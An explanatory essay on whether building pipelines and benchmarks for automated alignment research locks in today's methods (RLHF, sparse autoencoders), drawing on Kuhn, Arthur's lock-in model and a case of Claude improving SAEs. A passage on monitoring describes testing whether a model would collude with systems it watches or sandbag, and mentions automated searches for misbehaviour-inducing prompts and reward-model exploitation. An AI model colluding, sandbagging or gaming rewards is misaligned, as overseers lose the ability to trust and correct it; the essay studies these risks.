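# Whether preparing today's alignment methods for automation locks in the current research paradigm

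## Today's alignment methods and the plan to automate research on them

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Few people do it, and the companies that build the most capable systems plan to hand much of it to AI agents. One worry is that the agents will work on the methods that are already set up for automation, even if more capable systems turn out to need something else. Suppose a laboratory can run five thousand AI researchers at once. Over several years, its staff have built a good pipeline for one family of training methods, with code that runs unattended, data in the right format, and a benchmark that returns a score within the hour. For every other approach, they have some papers and a few half-finished scripts. The agents can make progress on the first family of methods from the first day,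 so they keep improving it instead of developing the others.

Much of today's tooling developed around two techniques. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and its variants to shape a model's behaviour, and many researchers use sparse autoencoders to study what happens inside a model.

### Training on human preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The model can then continue almost any document, including an insult or a recipe for poison. Next, they usually train it further on examples of good answers. RLHF comes after that and begins with comparisons, in which the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. Comparisons are easy to collect, because most people can pick the better of two summaries much faster than they can write a good one.

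Next, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The usual recipe turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of one half of being chosen. If one leads by two points, its probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

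Only then do developers train the language model itself, which at this stage they call the policy. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is not the whole objective, however. Developers maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the current policy, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the original model, and β sets how much drift costs. If training has made some answer twenty times as likely as it was and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points of reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate of human judgement, fitted to the sort of answers the original model gives. Far from those answers its scores mean little, and without the penalty training tends to settle on text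 that scores highly and that nobody likes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above has an exact formula, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward equals β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers put this expression into the preference formula and train the policy directly on the pairs, without reinforcement learning.

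Training on AI feedback replaces the person who compares the answers with a language model. The model checks both answers against a list of written principles and picks the one that fits them better. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is the best-known version. Labels then cost very little, but the labelling model's mistakes also enter the training data.

Both variants reuse most of what RLHF needs, so a team that already has prompts, code for comparing pairs of answers, and a test of which model people prefer can try either one without starting over.

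### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

RLHF changes a model's behavior without showing developers how the model produces it. To study that, researchers look at activations, the lists of numbers (often several thousand long) that each layer of the network produces as it processes a piece of text. A single number seldom has a clear meaning. The same one may be high for legal prose, Korean and closing brackets. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so each concept corresponds to a direction, a pattern spread across many numbers.

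A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions. Its first half, the encoder, converts an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, none of them negative and most of them zero. In the second half, the decoder, each feature has a direction of its own, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the strengths to produce a reconstruction x̂. (Real SAEs also add a constant.) Training minimises

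loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much extra reconstruction error would offset a given reduction in feature strength.

To see what the penalty does, suppose each activation has only two numbers, λ is 0.1, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation to explain is (3, 4).

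| Feature strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all zero | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| f₁ = 3, f₂ = 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| f₃ = 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f₃ = 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Features 1 and 2 together rebuild the activation perfectly, and so does feature 3 alone, but the loss is lower with one feature than with two. The penalty also means that the lowest loss comes from setting f₃ slightly below its true value of 5. Researchers call this error shrinkage, and some later designs avoid it by capping the number of active features instead of using this penalty. In real training, the SAE learns both the directions and the strengths from a very large number of activations, so it learns a direction like (0.6, 0.8) only if that pattern occurs often.

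Researchers then have to work out what the features represent. To label a feature, they collect the passages in which it is strongest and look for what those passages have in common, a job they now often give to a language model. They can also add the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and check whether the output changes as they would expect if the label were right. Alignment researchers hoped to use such features to check models for deception. A feature that reliably tracked an intention to deceive would let developers check a model without relying on what it says about itself, though some interpretability teams have since scaled back this hope.

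### What an automated alignment researcher is

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and iterates on the results. The agent is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and choose its next step based on the output. For example, a person might ask an AAR to make a model less prone to flattery. The AAR would read the training code, guess that the preference data reward flattering answers, filter the data, retrain the model and check its score on a flattery test. If the score had not improved, it would try something else. Anthropic has already run experiments with such agents.

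Having AI carry out a procedure that humans designed may be called pipeline automation. An example is a system that trains an SAE on every layer of each new model and labels the features. Research automation goes further because the AI also chooses what to try, including, in principle, whether to train an SAE at all.

OpenAI adopted the idea early, giving a new team the goal in 2023 of building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The team no longer exists, but OpenAI still pursues the goal. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI posted on September 6, 2026, gives the prospect of solving alignment as one reason for automating AI research, since an automated AI researcher could also do safety or alignment work.

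There are two reasons for the plan. The first is that alignment researchers are scarce. Training a good one takes years, whereas a company with a model that can do the job can run thousands of copies of it. The second is that companies are automating capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. If agents doubled the pace of that research while alignment research continued at human speed, a laboratory would have to make two years' worth of new capability safe with each year's worth of alignment work. It could slow its capabilities research or find more alignment labour, and AI is the only source of labour that could grow fast enough.

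The companies do not present this as a solved problem. They envision recursive self-improvement, which Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* as the use of AI models to design and build more capable successors with little human intervention. Kahn reports that some people hope it would produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear that alignment would fall behind. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

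The modest form of the plan needs only agents about as good as the best human experts to start with. They would help align the next generation of models, which would help align the one after, and people could check the work throughout.

How well people can check automated alignment research depends on the kind of work. A change to a training recipe produces a score. An experiment on why models deceive produces data that other researchers can question and try to reproduce. But an argument that some new type of system will be safe to deploy may produce neither, so people can only judge it by reasoning, and they may disagree. Developers can most easily train and supervise agents on work that produces a score. Work on RLHF and SAEs produces plenty of scores, such as how often people prefer the new model's answers, or how much reconstruction error remains for a given number of active features.

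### How far automation had come by late 2026

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its September post reported that it had done so. OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts all running time, useful or not, so Kahn's description of it as three days of research output per human day is too generous. OpenAI's breakdown of the agents' output by phase of research is more informative. The phases range from deciding what to work on, through designing, building and running experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. Every category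 had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total, and people still set the research priorities.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", came out on November 18. It estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, but notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex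 coding for inference, the software that serves a finished model to its users.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress from outside the companies. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks and gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's original plot showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling about every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

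Extrapolating METR's trend gives time horizons that seem hard to reconcile with a success rate below one half on jobs of two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally, and concludes that the benchmarks overstate what agents can do in practice. That seems right, though the two measures cover different kinds of work. METR finds the steadiest gains on tasks whose answers can be checked, while OpenAI's sample is whatever its researchers happened to delegate during messier projects. Both measures are rising quickly.

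Anthropic reports a similar trend. By its own index, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the index come from Claude itself. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the company from the inside and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. This was not a controlled experiment, and outsiders cannot fully check it because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

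Agents do worse at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a routine part of alignment research, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to a task such as choosing a new research direction.

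According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers made similar complaints in interviews for the November report, criticising the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing around the start of September, and credited those ideas to people. They said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released in November. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

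## What lock-in means, and the argument that preparation causes it

People who worry about the direction of automated alignment research combine the idea of a paradigm, from the history of science, with the idea of lock-in, from economics. A paradigm is what the researchers in a field have in common. Lock-in occurs when people stay with one option after a better one has appeared.

### Paradigms in alignment research

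Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used "paradigm" for a widely recognised scientific achievement that, for a time, gives a community its model problems and solutions. Physicists who had learned from Newton's *Principia*, for example, knew which problems were worth attempting, which mathematics to use and what a finished solution looked like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* says that such an achievement suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and sets the standard for judging the solutions. Kuhn also used the word more broadly, for everything a scientific community shares. In this report, a paradigm is a shared set of model problems, methods and standards of success that guides a field's ordinary work.

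Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fits this description well. Early papers showed that an SAE could find features that people could label. They also left puzzles, such as shrinkage. Researchers worked on shrinkage by adjusting the SAE, and judged each adjustment by its reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. A newcomer can learn the problem, the method and the standard from a handful of papers.

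*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, has always had a paradigm. Sharkey says the field inherited it from computational neuroscience, along with the assumptions that networks represent things and that one representation can spread across many neurons. Sharkey also describes smaller paradigms within the field, called "waves", and places SAEs in the second. Sharkey concedes that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

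Alignment research as a whole looks less settled, with several local paradigms but no general one. Kuhn thought that an immature science has competing schools, which spend much of their effort arguing about fundamentals. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether good behaviour in today's tests is much evidence that far more capable systems will behave well, and so about what would count as a solution.

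The local paradigms also supply the work that is easiest to give to an AI agent. In the chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn says a paradigm gives researchers a way to choose problems they can assume have solutions. He adds that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that cannot be stated using its concepts and instruments. Showing that a system much more capable than its developers is safe may be such a problem.

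Kuhn defended commitment to a paradigm. He argued that while its tools keep solving problems, a science advances fastest by using them with confidence, and that "retooling is an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it". For sixty years, calculations from Newton's laws gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the law, not in the law itself. Until then, an observer would have had trouble telling whether physicists were right to keep the law or were just being stubborn.

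### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier choices as well as on the merits of the options. Two laboratories with equally good staff who read the same papers might use different methods ten years later because they hired different people in the first year. Almost everything that lasts is path dependent, including languages, laws and software.

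Lock-in is narrower. It is continued use of a method because of past investment in it, although a better one is available and worth the cost of switching. That cost covers new code, data, measures and skills, and the time it takes for people to trust the new method. Write V(old) for the value of carrying on with the present method from today, V(new) for the value of the alternative over the same period, and C for the switching cost. Lock-in then requires

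V(new) − V(old) > C

and past investment has to be the reason people stay. Suppose that carrying on would produce 100 units of useful safety work over two years and the alternative would produce 130. If switching costs 20 units, a team that stays put because of what it has already built is locked in. If switching costs 50, staying is the right decision, even if everyone wishes the team had started differently. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, make the same point about factories. A firm sensibly keeps an inferior machine for as long as running it costs less than buying and running a better one.

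Widespread use of a method is therefore poor evidence of lock-in. Developers may all train on human preferences because no available alternative works as well, which would be justified convergence. A laboratory may also put nine-tenths of its agents on reward models for six months before a release and then reassign them. That is a temporary focus, though it can be hard to recognise as such until the six months are over.

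Writers on humanity's long-term future use "lock-in" on a much larger scale, to mean that one set of values or one group's political power becomes permanent. A laboratory could spend three years on a poor interpretability method without causing that kind of lock-in, though it might happen if a serious alignment failure followed.

In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) compares science in general to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error. Gradient descent can stop where no small change helps, even if a distant point would be far better. Mabrok argues that science gets stuck in this way because of habits of human thought, inherited mathematics and notation, and institutions such as peer review and grant committees. Hill-climbing, in which an agent repeatedly changes a method and keeps the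 changes that raise a measured score, can get stuck in the same way.

Much of this may be true of alignment research, but it is not enough for lock-in, because a better framework might exist but take more effort to find than it is worth. It is also hard to test a claim that compares existing science with frameworks no one has built.

### Which kind of path dependence the worry needs

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory adopts training method A in its first year, when it could have adopted B.

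In first-degree path dependence, the early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. The laboratory picked A because a new employee knew it, and everyone still uses A five years later, but B would have been equally good.

In second-degree path dependence, B turns out to be better, but nobody could have known that when the laboratory chose. People may regret the choice, and it may be hard to undo. Liebowitz and Margolis do not call the choice inefficient, because no one could have done better with the knowledge they had.

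Third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error. The laboratory used A even though someone knew that B was better, or could feasibly have found out and acted on it.

The worry about preparation applies only to third-degree lock-in. A disaster caused by an unknowable mistake would be just as bad, but no advice about preparation could have prevented it. It therefore matters what a laboratory could have found out. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which nobody knows at first how good the competing technologies are. Each trial of a technology improves it and reveals more about its merits. Users acting separately may try too few options because, unlike a central planner, they don't count what everyone else learns from an experiment. A laboratory's failure to discover B would count as third-degree if it could have done so by assigning a twentieth of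 its agents to neglected methods and had reason to expect the search to be worthwhile.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such errors last in markets. For one to last, someone must know enough to choose correctly and yet fail to profit from it, which they consider rare. The owner of a better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. Their argument applies only partly to alignment. A company that delays a product to change its safety methods bears the cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. It could therefore know about a better method and still have a commercial reason to put off adopting it.

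### Arthur's model of adoption

The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, adopters arrive one at a time, and each must immediately choose technology A or B and keep it. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because experience improves it. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price.

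Two equally common types of adopter arrive in random order. In a numerical example, type R initially values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, while type S values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for both types.

| Earlier adoptions of A and B | R's value for A and B | S's value for A and B | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 and 8 | 8 and 10 | R takes A, S takes B |
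| 5 and 2 | 12.5 and 9 | 10.5 and 11 | R takes A, S takes B |
| 6 and 2 | 13 and 9 | 11 and 11 | R takes A, S is indifferent |
| 7 and 2 | 13.5 and 9 | 11.5 and 11 | both take A |

Once A leads by more than 4, even people who started out preferring B choose A. Their choices increase the lead, so nobody ever chooses B again. Likewise, if B gets more than 4 ahead, nobody ever chooses A again. Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, as if by coin toss, and the lead eventually crosses one of the two thresholds.

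With these numbers, this takes about 20 adoptions on average if indifferent adopters choose at random, as they do in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note on the model. Each technology wins half the time overall, but A wins 62% of the time if the first adopter is of type R.

Reversing the outcome also becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by 5, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade the next type S adopter to take B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 48. Arthur concluded that an economy can lock in to a path that may not be efficient, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change.

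The result depends on returns continuing to rise. Arthur notes in an earlier version of the analysis, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off. The gains seem likely to level off for at least some research methods. For example, researchers may learn a great deal from the first ten experiments with a new kind of SAE but very little from the thousandth.

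### When every adopter is a copy of one model

Either technology can win under Arthur's random arrivals because the adopters have different preferences. A laboratory that runs five thousand copies of one AI model may have only one type of adopter. If the model has type R's preferences, the first copy chooses A. For the second copy, A is worth 10.5 and B is still worth 8, so it also chooses A. After a hundred adoptions, A is worth 60 and B is worth 8. No order of arrival could put B ahead, so the model's initial preference decides the outcome.

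If every copy has the same preferences, preparation either has no effect or decides the outcome. Suppose they all have type S's preferences, valuing B at 10 and A at 8, and the laboratory has built tools that make A easier to use. If the tools add 1 point to A's value, every copy still chooses B, but if they add 3, every copy chooses A. In a mixed population of R and S, adding 1 point would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, so B could still win.

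Whether this does harm depends on how quickly each method improves. In the 1983 paper, Arthur shows that, with identical adopters, the outcome is efficient if both technologies improve at the same rate and may be inefficient if they do not. Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce an example from the 1989 article in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster. If every adopter's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, B is the better choice for any group larger than thirty. Agents that look only at their own next experiment would never choose B, because A has the higher payoff today.

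A laboratory has a remedy that Arthur's adopters lack, because it controls all of its agents. It can assign the first few dozen to B and accept poor results for a while. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that foresight and ownership solve the same problem in markets. By their figures, if a hundred firms were choosing between two locations with these payoffs, an owner of all the land at A could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract them. An owner of all the land at B could spend up to 2,090, and so outbid the owner of A.

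But the laboratory would need some reason to think that B improves faster, and it can't know in advance how much a research method will yield. Copies of a model are also not perfectly interchangeable, since different instructions or randomness in text generation can send them in different directions. Experiments are needed to determine how far agents converge in practice.

### Three hard cases

Replacing an SAE's activation function is about the smallest change researchers can make to it. The activation function is the rule that turns the encoder's raw output into feature strengths, for example by setting every negative number to zero. Another rule may improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but the problem and the standard of success stay the same, so this is ordinary work within a paradigm. An agent that tries forty such rules would be locked in if past investment in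 SAEs kept it on that work when a better approach was available and worth adopting, but not merely because the work is narrow.

Replacing RLHF with DPO changes more, because some of the developers' code becomes useless. But they still train on pairs of answers, and success still means producing answers that people prefer, so this is a change of method within a paradigm. A team that kept RLHF only because it had worked on its reward model for a year could meet the definition of lock-in, if DPO were better for its purposes and easy enough to adopt. That would be a minor case. The larger worry is that agents will move freely among such methods and never question whether human preferences are the right thing to train on.

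Parameter decomposition is a better candidate for a change of paradigm. An SAE takes apart activations, whereas parameter decomposition takes apart the weights, the numbers that training leaves fixed in the network. Take a layer that doubles its first input and triples its second. Its weights form a matrix W, which researchers could write as the sum of two simpler matrices:

W = [2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3]

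The input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 0), even if researchers delete the second matrix. For the input (0, 1), they can delete the first matrix without changing the output. Each matrix is a separate mechanism, and a given input may need only one of them. According to Sharkey, the parts of a good decomposition of a real network must add up to the original weights, any one input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible.

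Sharkey argues that parameter decomposition changes the basic unit of explanation. Researchers who use SAEs treat features as fundamental, whereas parameter decomposition starts from mechanisms and defines a feature as whatever property of the input activates a mechanism. Reconstruction error on activations is no longer the right test, so a benchmark built for SAEs would not show whether parameter decomposition had succeeded. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives an early version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, as an example of a completely new paradigm. Sharkey, who works on the method, was more cautious, writing in 2025 that it was not yet scalable or robust enough to show in practice that it resolved the problems with SAEs.

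Researchers who stayed with SAEs at that point were therefore not necessarily locked in. A young method often performs worse than a mature one, and it has to be developed before the two can be compared fairly. The switching cost includes that development. Lock-in would begin when the expected gain from switching exceeded the full switching cost and agents still kept working on SAEs because the SAE tools were ready.

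### The argument in four premises

The argument that preparation causes lock-in has four premises. They come from separate sources, and the following is a reconstruction:

1. Preparation steers what automated researchers try.
2. Left alone, automated researchers stay with familiar methods when better ones are within reach.
3. Cheap AI labour does not make it easy enough to change course in time.
4. Safety needs something that extending current methods will not provide.

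Hobbhahn's proposals show why the first premise is plausible, although Hobbhahn supports automation. They include pipelines that developers can plug each new model into, metrics for sorting thousands of AI-generated proposals, and a stock of well-defined projects for agents. Whoever writes those projects and metrics strongly influences what the agents do.

Some kinds of research are also much easier to prepare for than others. Hobbhahn expects agents to take over experiments with SAE activation functions soon. Finding better ways to label features is somewhat harder, and finding new paradigms is much harder. Preparing for a new paradigm would mainly mean working out how to evaluate one, which Hobbhahn thinks interpretability researchers have struggled to do for years.

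The second premise is that agents will keep working on existing methods unless they are instructed to look elsewhere. Arthur's model gives one reason to expect this, since each agent may gain more from the method that earlier work has improved. Kuhn gives another from the history of science, where researchers seldom develop alternatives while their existing tools still solve problems. Neither source is evidence about AI agents. Mabrok considers both that AI could be used to explore unfamiliar frameworks and that it could amplify lock-in.

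The third premise depends on timing. Hobbhahn thinks a period of three months to three years might largely determine how AI turns out. Agents can rewrite code quickly, but Hobbhahn expects little speed-up in changing an organisation's habits or persuading a company to release scarce computing power. A change of method that takes eighteen months might be quick for science but still come too late.

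A commenter on Hobbhahn's post comes close to stating the fourth premise. The commenter warns that automating empirical alignment research without its theoretical and philosophical foundations will probably set off recursive self-improvement without a framework that could hold up to superintelligence, and considers automated interpretability especially likely to cause this. If that premise is false, lock-in could still waste a great deal of research, but extending the familiar methods would be enough for safety.

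Even if all four premises are true, laboratories should stop preparing only if preparing would lead to a worse outcome than not preparing. Agents without prepared tools would still have learned from published papers and public code, where RLHF and SAEs are already prominent, and they would probably get less alignment work done before the next generation of models arrived.

Suppose unprepared agents would complete 1,000 alignment projects, 200 of them on new approaches. Suppose preparation raises the total to 3,000 but cuts the share spent on new approaches from 20% to 10%. The agents would then complete 300 projects on new approaches, 100 more than without preparation. If the share fell to 5%, they would complete only 150, and preparation would have reduced the search for alternatives. Apart from its effect on the number of projects, preparation could also lead a company to train a more dangerous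 model sooner because it saw good scores on familiar benchmarks.

Hobbhahn expects AI systems as capable as top human researchers to make almost all of today's preparation obsolete. Preparation is meant to provide a head start of months or years. If those systems discard the old tools that readily, preparation would allow more work to be done early with little effect on the later direction of research. For preparation to increase lock-in, the early tools would have to keep influencing research even after agents could replace them.

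## How prepared code, data and benchmarks shape what an AI researcher tries

Prepared code, data and benchmarks make some experiments easier to run and score than others. How strongly this steers an agent depends on the kind of asset, and people have proposed many kinds.

### What people propose to prepare

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn wants safety pipelines to improve on the day a new model comes out, as AI coding assistants do. One example is monitoring, in which a model that developers have reason to trust watches another model for bad behaviour. Before the next model is ready, staff write tests of whether it would collude with the systems it is meant to watch, and find a way to tell whether it is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). If the new model passes, it can start work at once in existing procedures, such as automated searches for prompts that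 make other models misbehave.

Hobbhahn says research automation also needs metrics that are hard to game and methods that improve with more computing power, and asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of computing power into a predictable gain. Hobbhahn also suggests that in some fields researchers should spend a meaningful part of their time writing up projects for agents to carry out, instead of doing the projects themselves.

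In interpretability, prepared code, data and benchmarks are best suited to small variations within a method, because running the experiments is most of the work. Hobbhahn expects agents to take over these variations soon. New paradigms also need theoretical insight, and Hobbhahn expects them to be much harder to automate than even the typical capabilities research project.

Another proposal is to record how alignment researchers work, including their document edits, screens and meetings, so that future models can learn from the process as well as the finished papers. Developers are also adapting interpretability software for agents. Nous Research, for example, offers *SAELens*, an optional set of instructions for its Hermes agent on using a popular SAE library. *Technical Acceleration Methods for AI Safety* (Leitgab, 2025) summarises a symposium at which speakers asked for trusted codebases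 and detailed specifications. One idea was a common standard for AI evaluations, which coding agents would consult to choose their next task and check their work.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants one large benchmark for AI safety research, since the existing ones are narrow. It would consist of "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can check. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, separates such tasks from ordinary empirical science, which is harder to evaluate, and from conceptual research, which may be harder still. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

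### An agent at work in an SAE pipeline

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes an agent that had most of these things. It worked on a benchmark Chanin had recently helped build.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, get around this by generating artificial activations from features they define themselves. The standard version has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions. For every sample, a program chooses which features are active and how strongly, and then computes

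a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + … + b

where the d's are the directions, the c's are the strengths (mostly zero) and b is a constant. Some features tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

The SAE receives only the activations. Its main score, F1, compares the samples in which each SAE feature is active with those in which the best-matching true feature is active. If p is the share of the SAE feature's activations that are correct and r is the share of true occurrences that it catches, then

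F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

A feature with p = 0.9 and r = 0.8 scores about 0.85. The best SAE in the original tests averaged 0.88, while a classifier trained on the right answers reached 0.97.

Chanin gave Claude Opus 4.6 a server, a repository of SAE code and a file describing the task and listing some ideas. Claude repeatedly chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE in about 20 minutes on one GPU, and reported the result. Five changes raised F1 to 0.95 by morning and, with occasional input from Chanin, to 0.97 within another day.

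| Change to the SAE | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Start training with more active features and gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Block some training signals between the levels of a nested SAE | An option in Chanin's code, plus a hint |
| Correct the feature strengths in a second step | A 2010 paper that Claude found |
| Give more weight to samples that the SAE reconstructs badly | A paper on SAEs that Claude found |
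| Sort features by how often they are active | Chanin |

The second-step correction, which Claude adapted from a technique called LISTA, impressed Chanin most. For example, an SAE might have feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and use only two features at a time. Given the activation (3, 1), the encoder takes the dot product with each direction and gets strengths of 3, 1 and 2.6. It keeps the first and third, but their directions overlap, so the reconstruction overshoots to (4.56, 2.08), with a squared error of 3.6. Claude's version subtracts this reconstruction from the activation, passes the difference, (−1.56, −1.08), through the encoder and adds 0.3 times the result to the strengths. The two strengths fall to 2.53 and 2.06, and the squared error falls to about 1.0.

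Chanin had not heard of LISTA, so Claude was not confined to the ideas on the list. But the new method still produces feature strengths and directions, like the old one. Bart Bussmann ran several Claude agents on the same benchmark and got a different improvement, with an F1 of 0.989. Their method also refines an SAE, by checking each active feature and dropping it if the reconstruction does not need it.

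This is weak evidence that agents stick to SAEs, because Chanin had asked Claude to build better SAEs. The example is more useful for showing which parts of the pipeline would limit an agent with a broader task.

### Where the search narrows

Helper code can make an experiment much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open software, built a library that labels SAE features automatically. The group estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of the model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. An agent that wanted to label the parts of a parameter decomposition would first have to build an equivalent library. Code also contains ideas. Two of the five improvements were already in Chanin's repository as settings that Claude could switch on.

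A dataset can fix the unit of analysis before the research begins. In SynthSAEBench, a program generates every activation as a sum of feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a lower-bound test, since a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that fails under the conditions it was designed for is unlikely to work on a real model. That is a good reason to use the benchmark for comparing SAEs. But parameter decomposition works on a network's weights, and the dataset doesn't include a network, so an agent using it to look for the best way to understand neural networks couldn't test that method.

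Benchmarks add a further restriction, because they can score only methods that produce the expected object. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, give an agent a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and a ready-trained SAE with 131,072 features. The agent writes test sentences, looks at which features respond, and submits the number of one feature. The overall score is the average of three parts:

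- rank, which compares how prominent the feature is among all active features with the prominence of one that experts chose;
- selectivity, which measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from texts that do not;
- steering, which measures how much more the model expresses the concept when the evaluators add the feature's direction to its activations.

Kimi K3, the best of ten agents, scored 65.8, while the experts' features scored 85.6. An agent that trained its own Portuguese classifier would have nothing to submit, even if the classifier worked well.

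Even among SAE features, the scoring rule affects which ones score well. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature with perfect selectivity and a steering score of 88.8, slightly above the expert feature's 85. Its overall score was only 64.2 because its rank score was 4. The rank score is 100 × 2rₑ / (r + rₑ), where r is the feature's average position in the list and rₑ is the expert feature's, so a score of 4 means that Sol's feature was about 49 times as far down the list. Whether this should count against the feature depends on how someone plans to use it.

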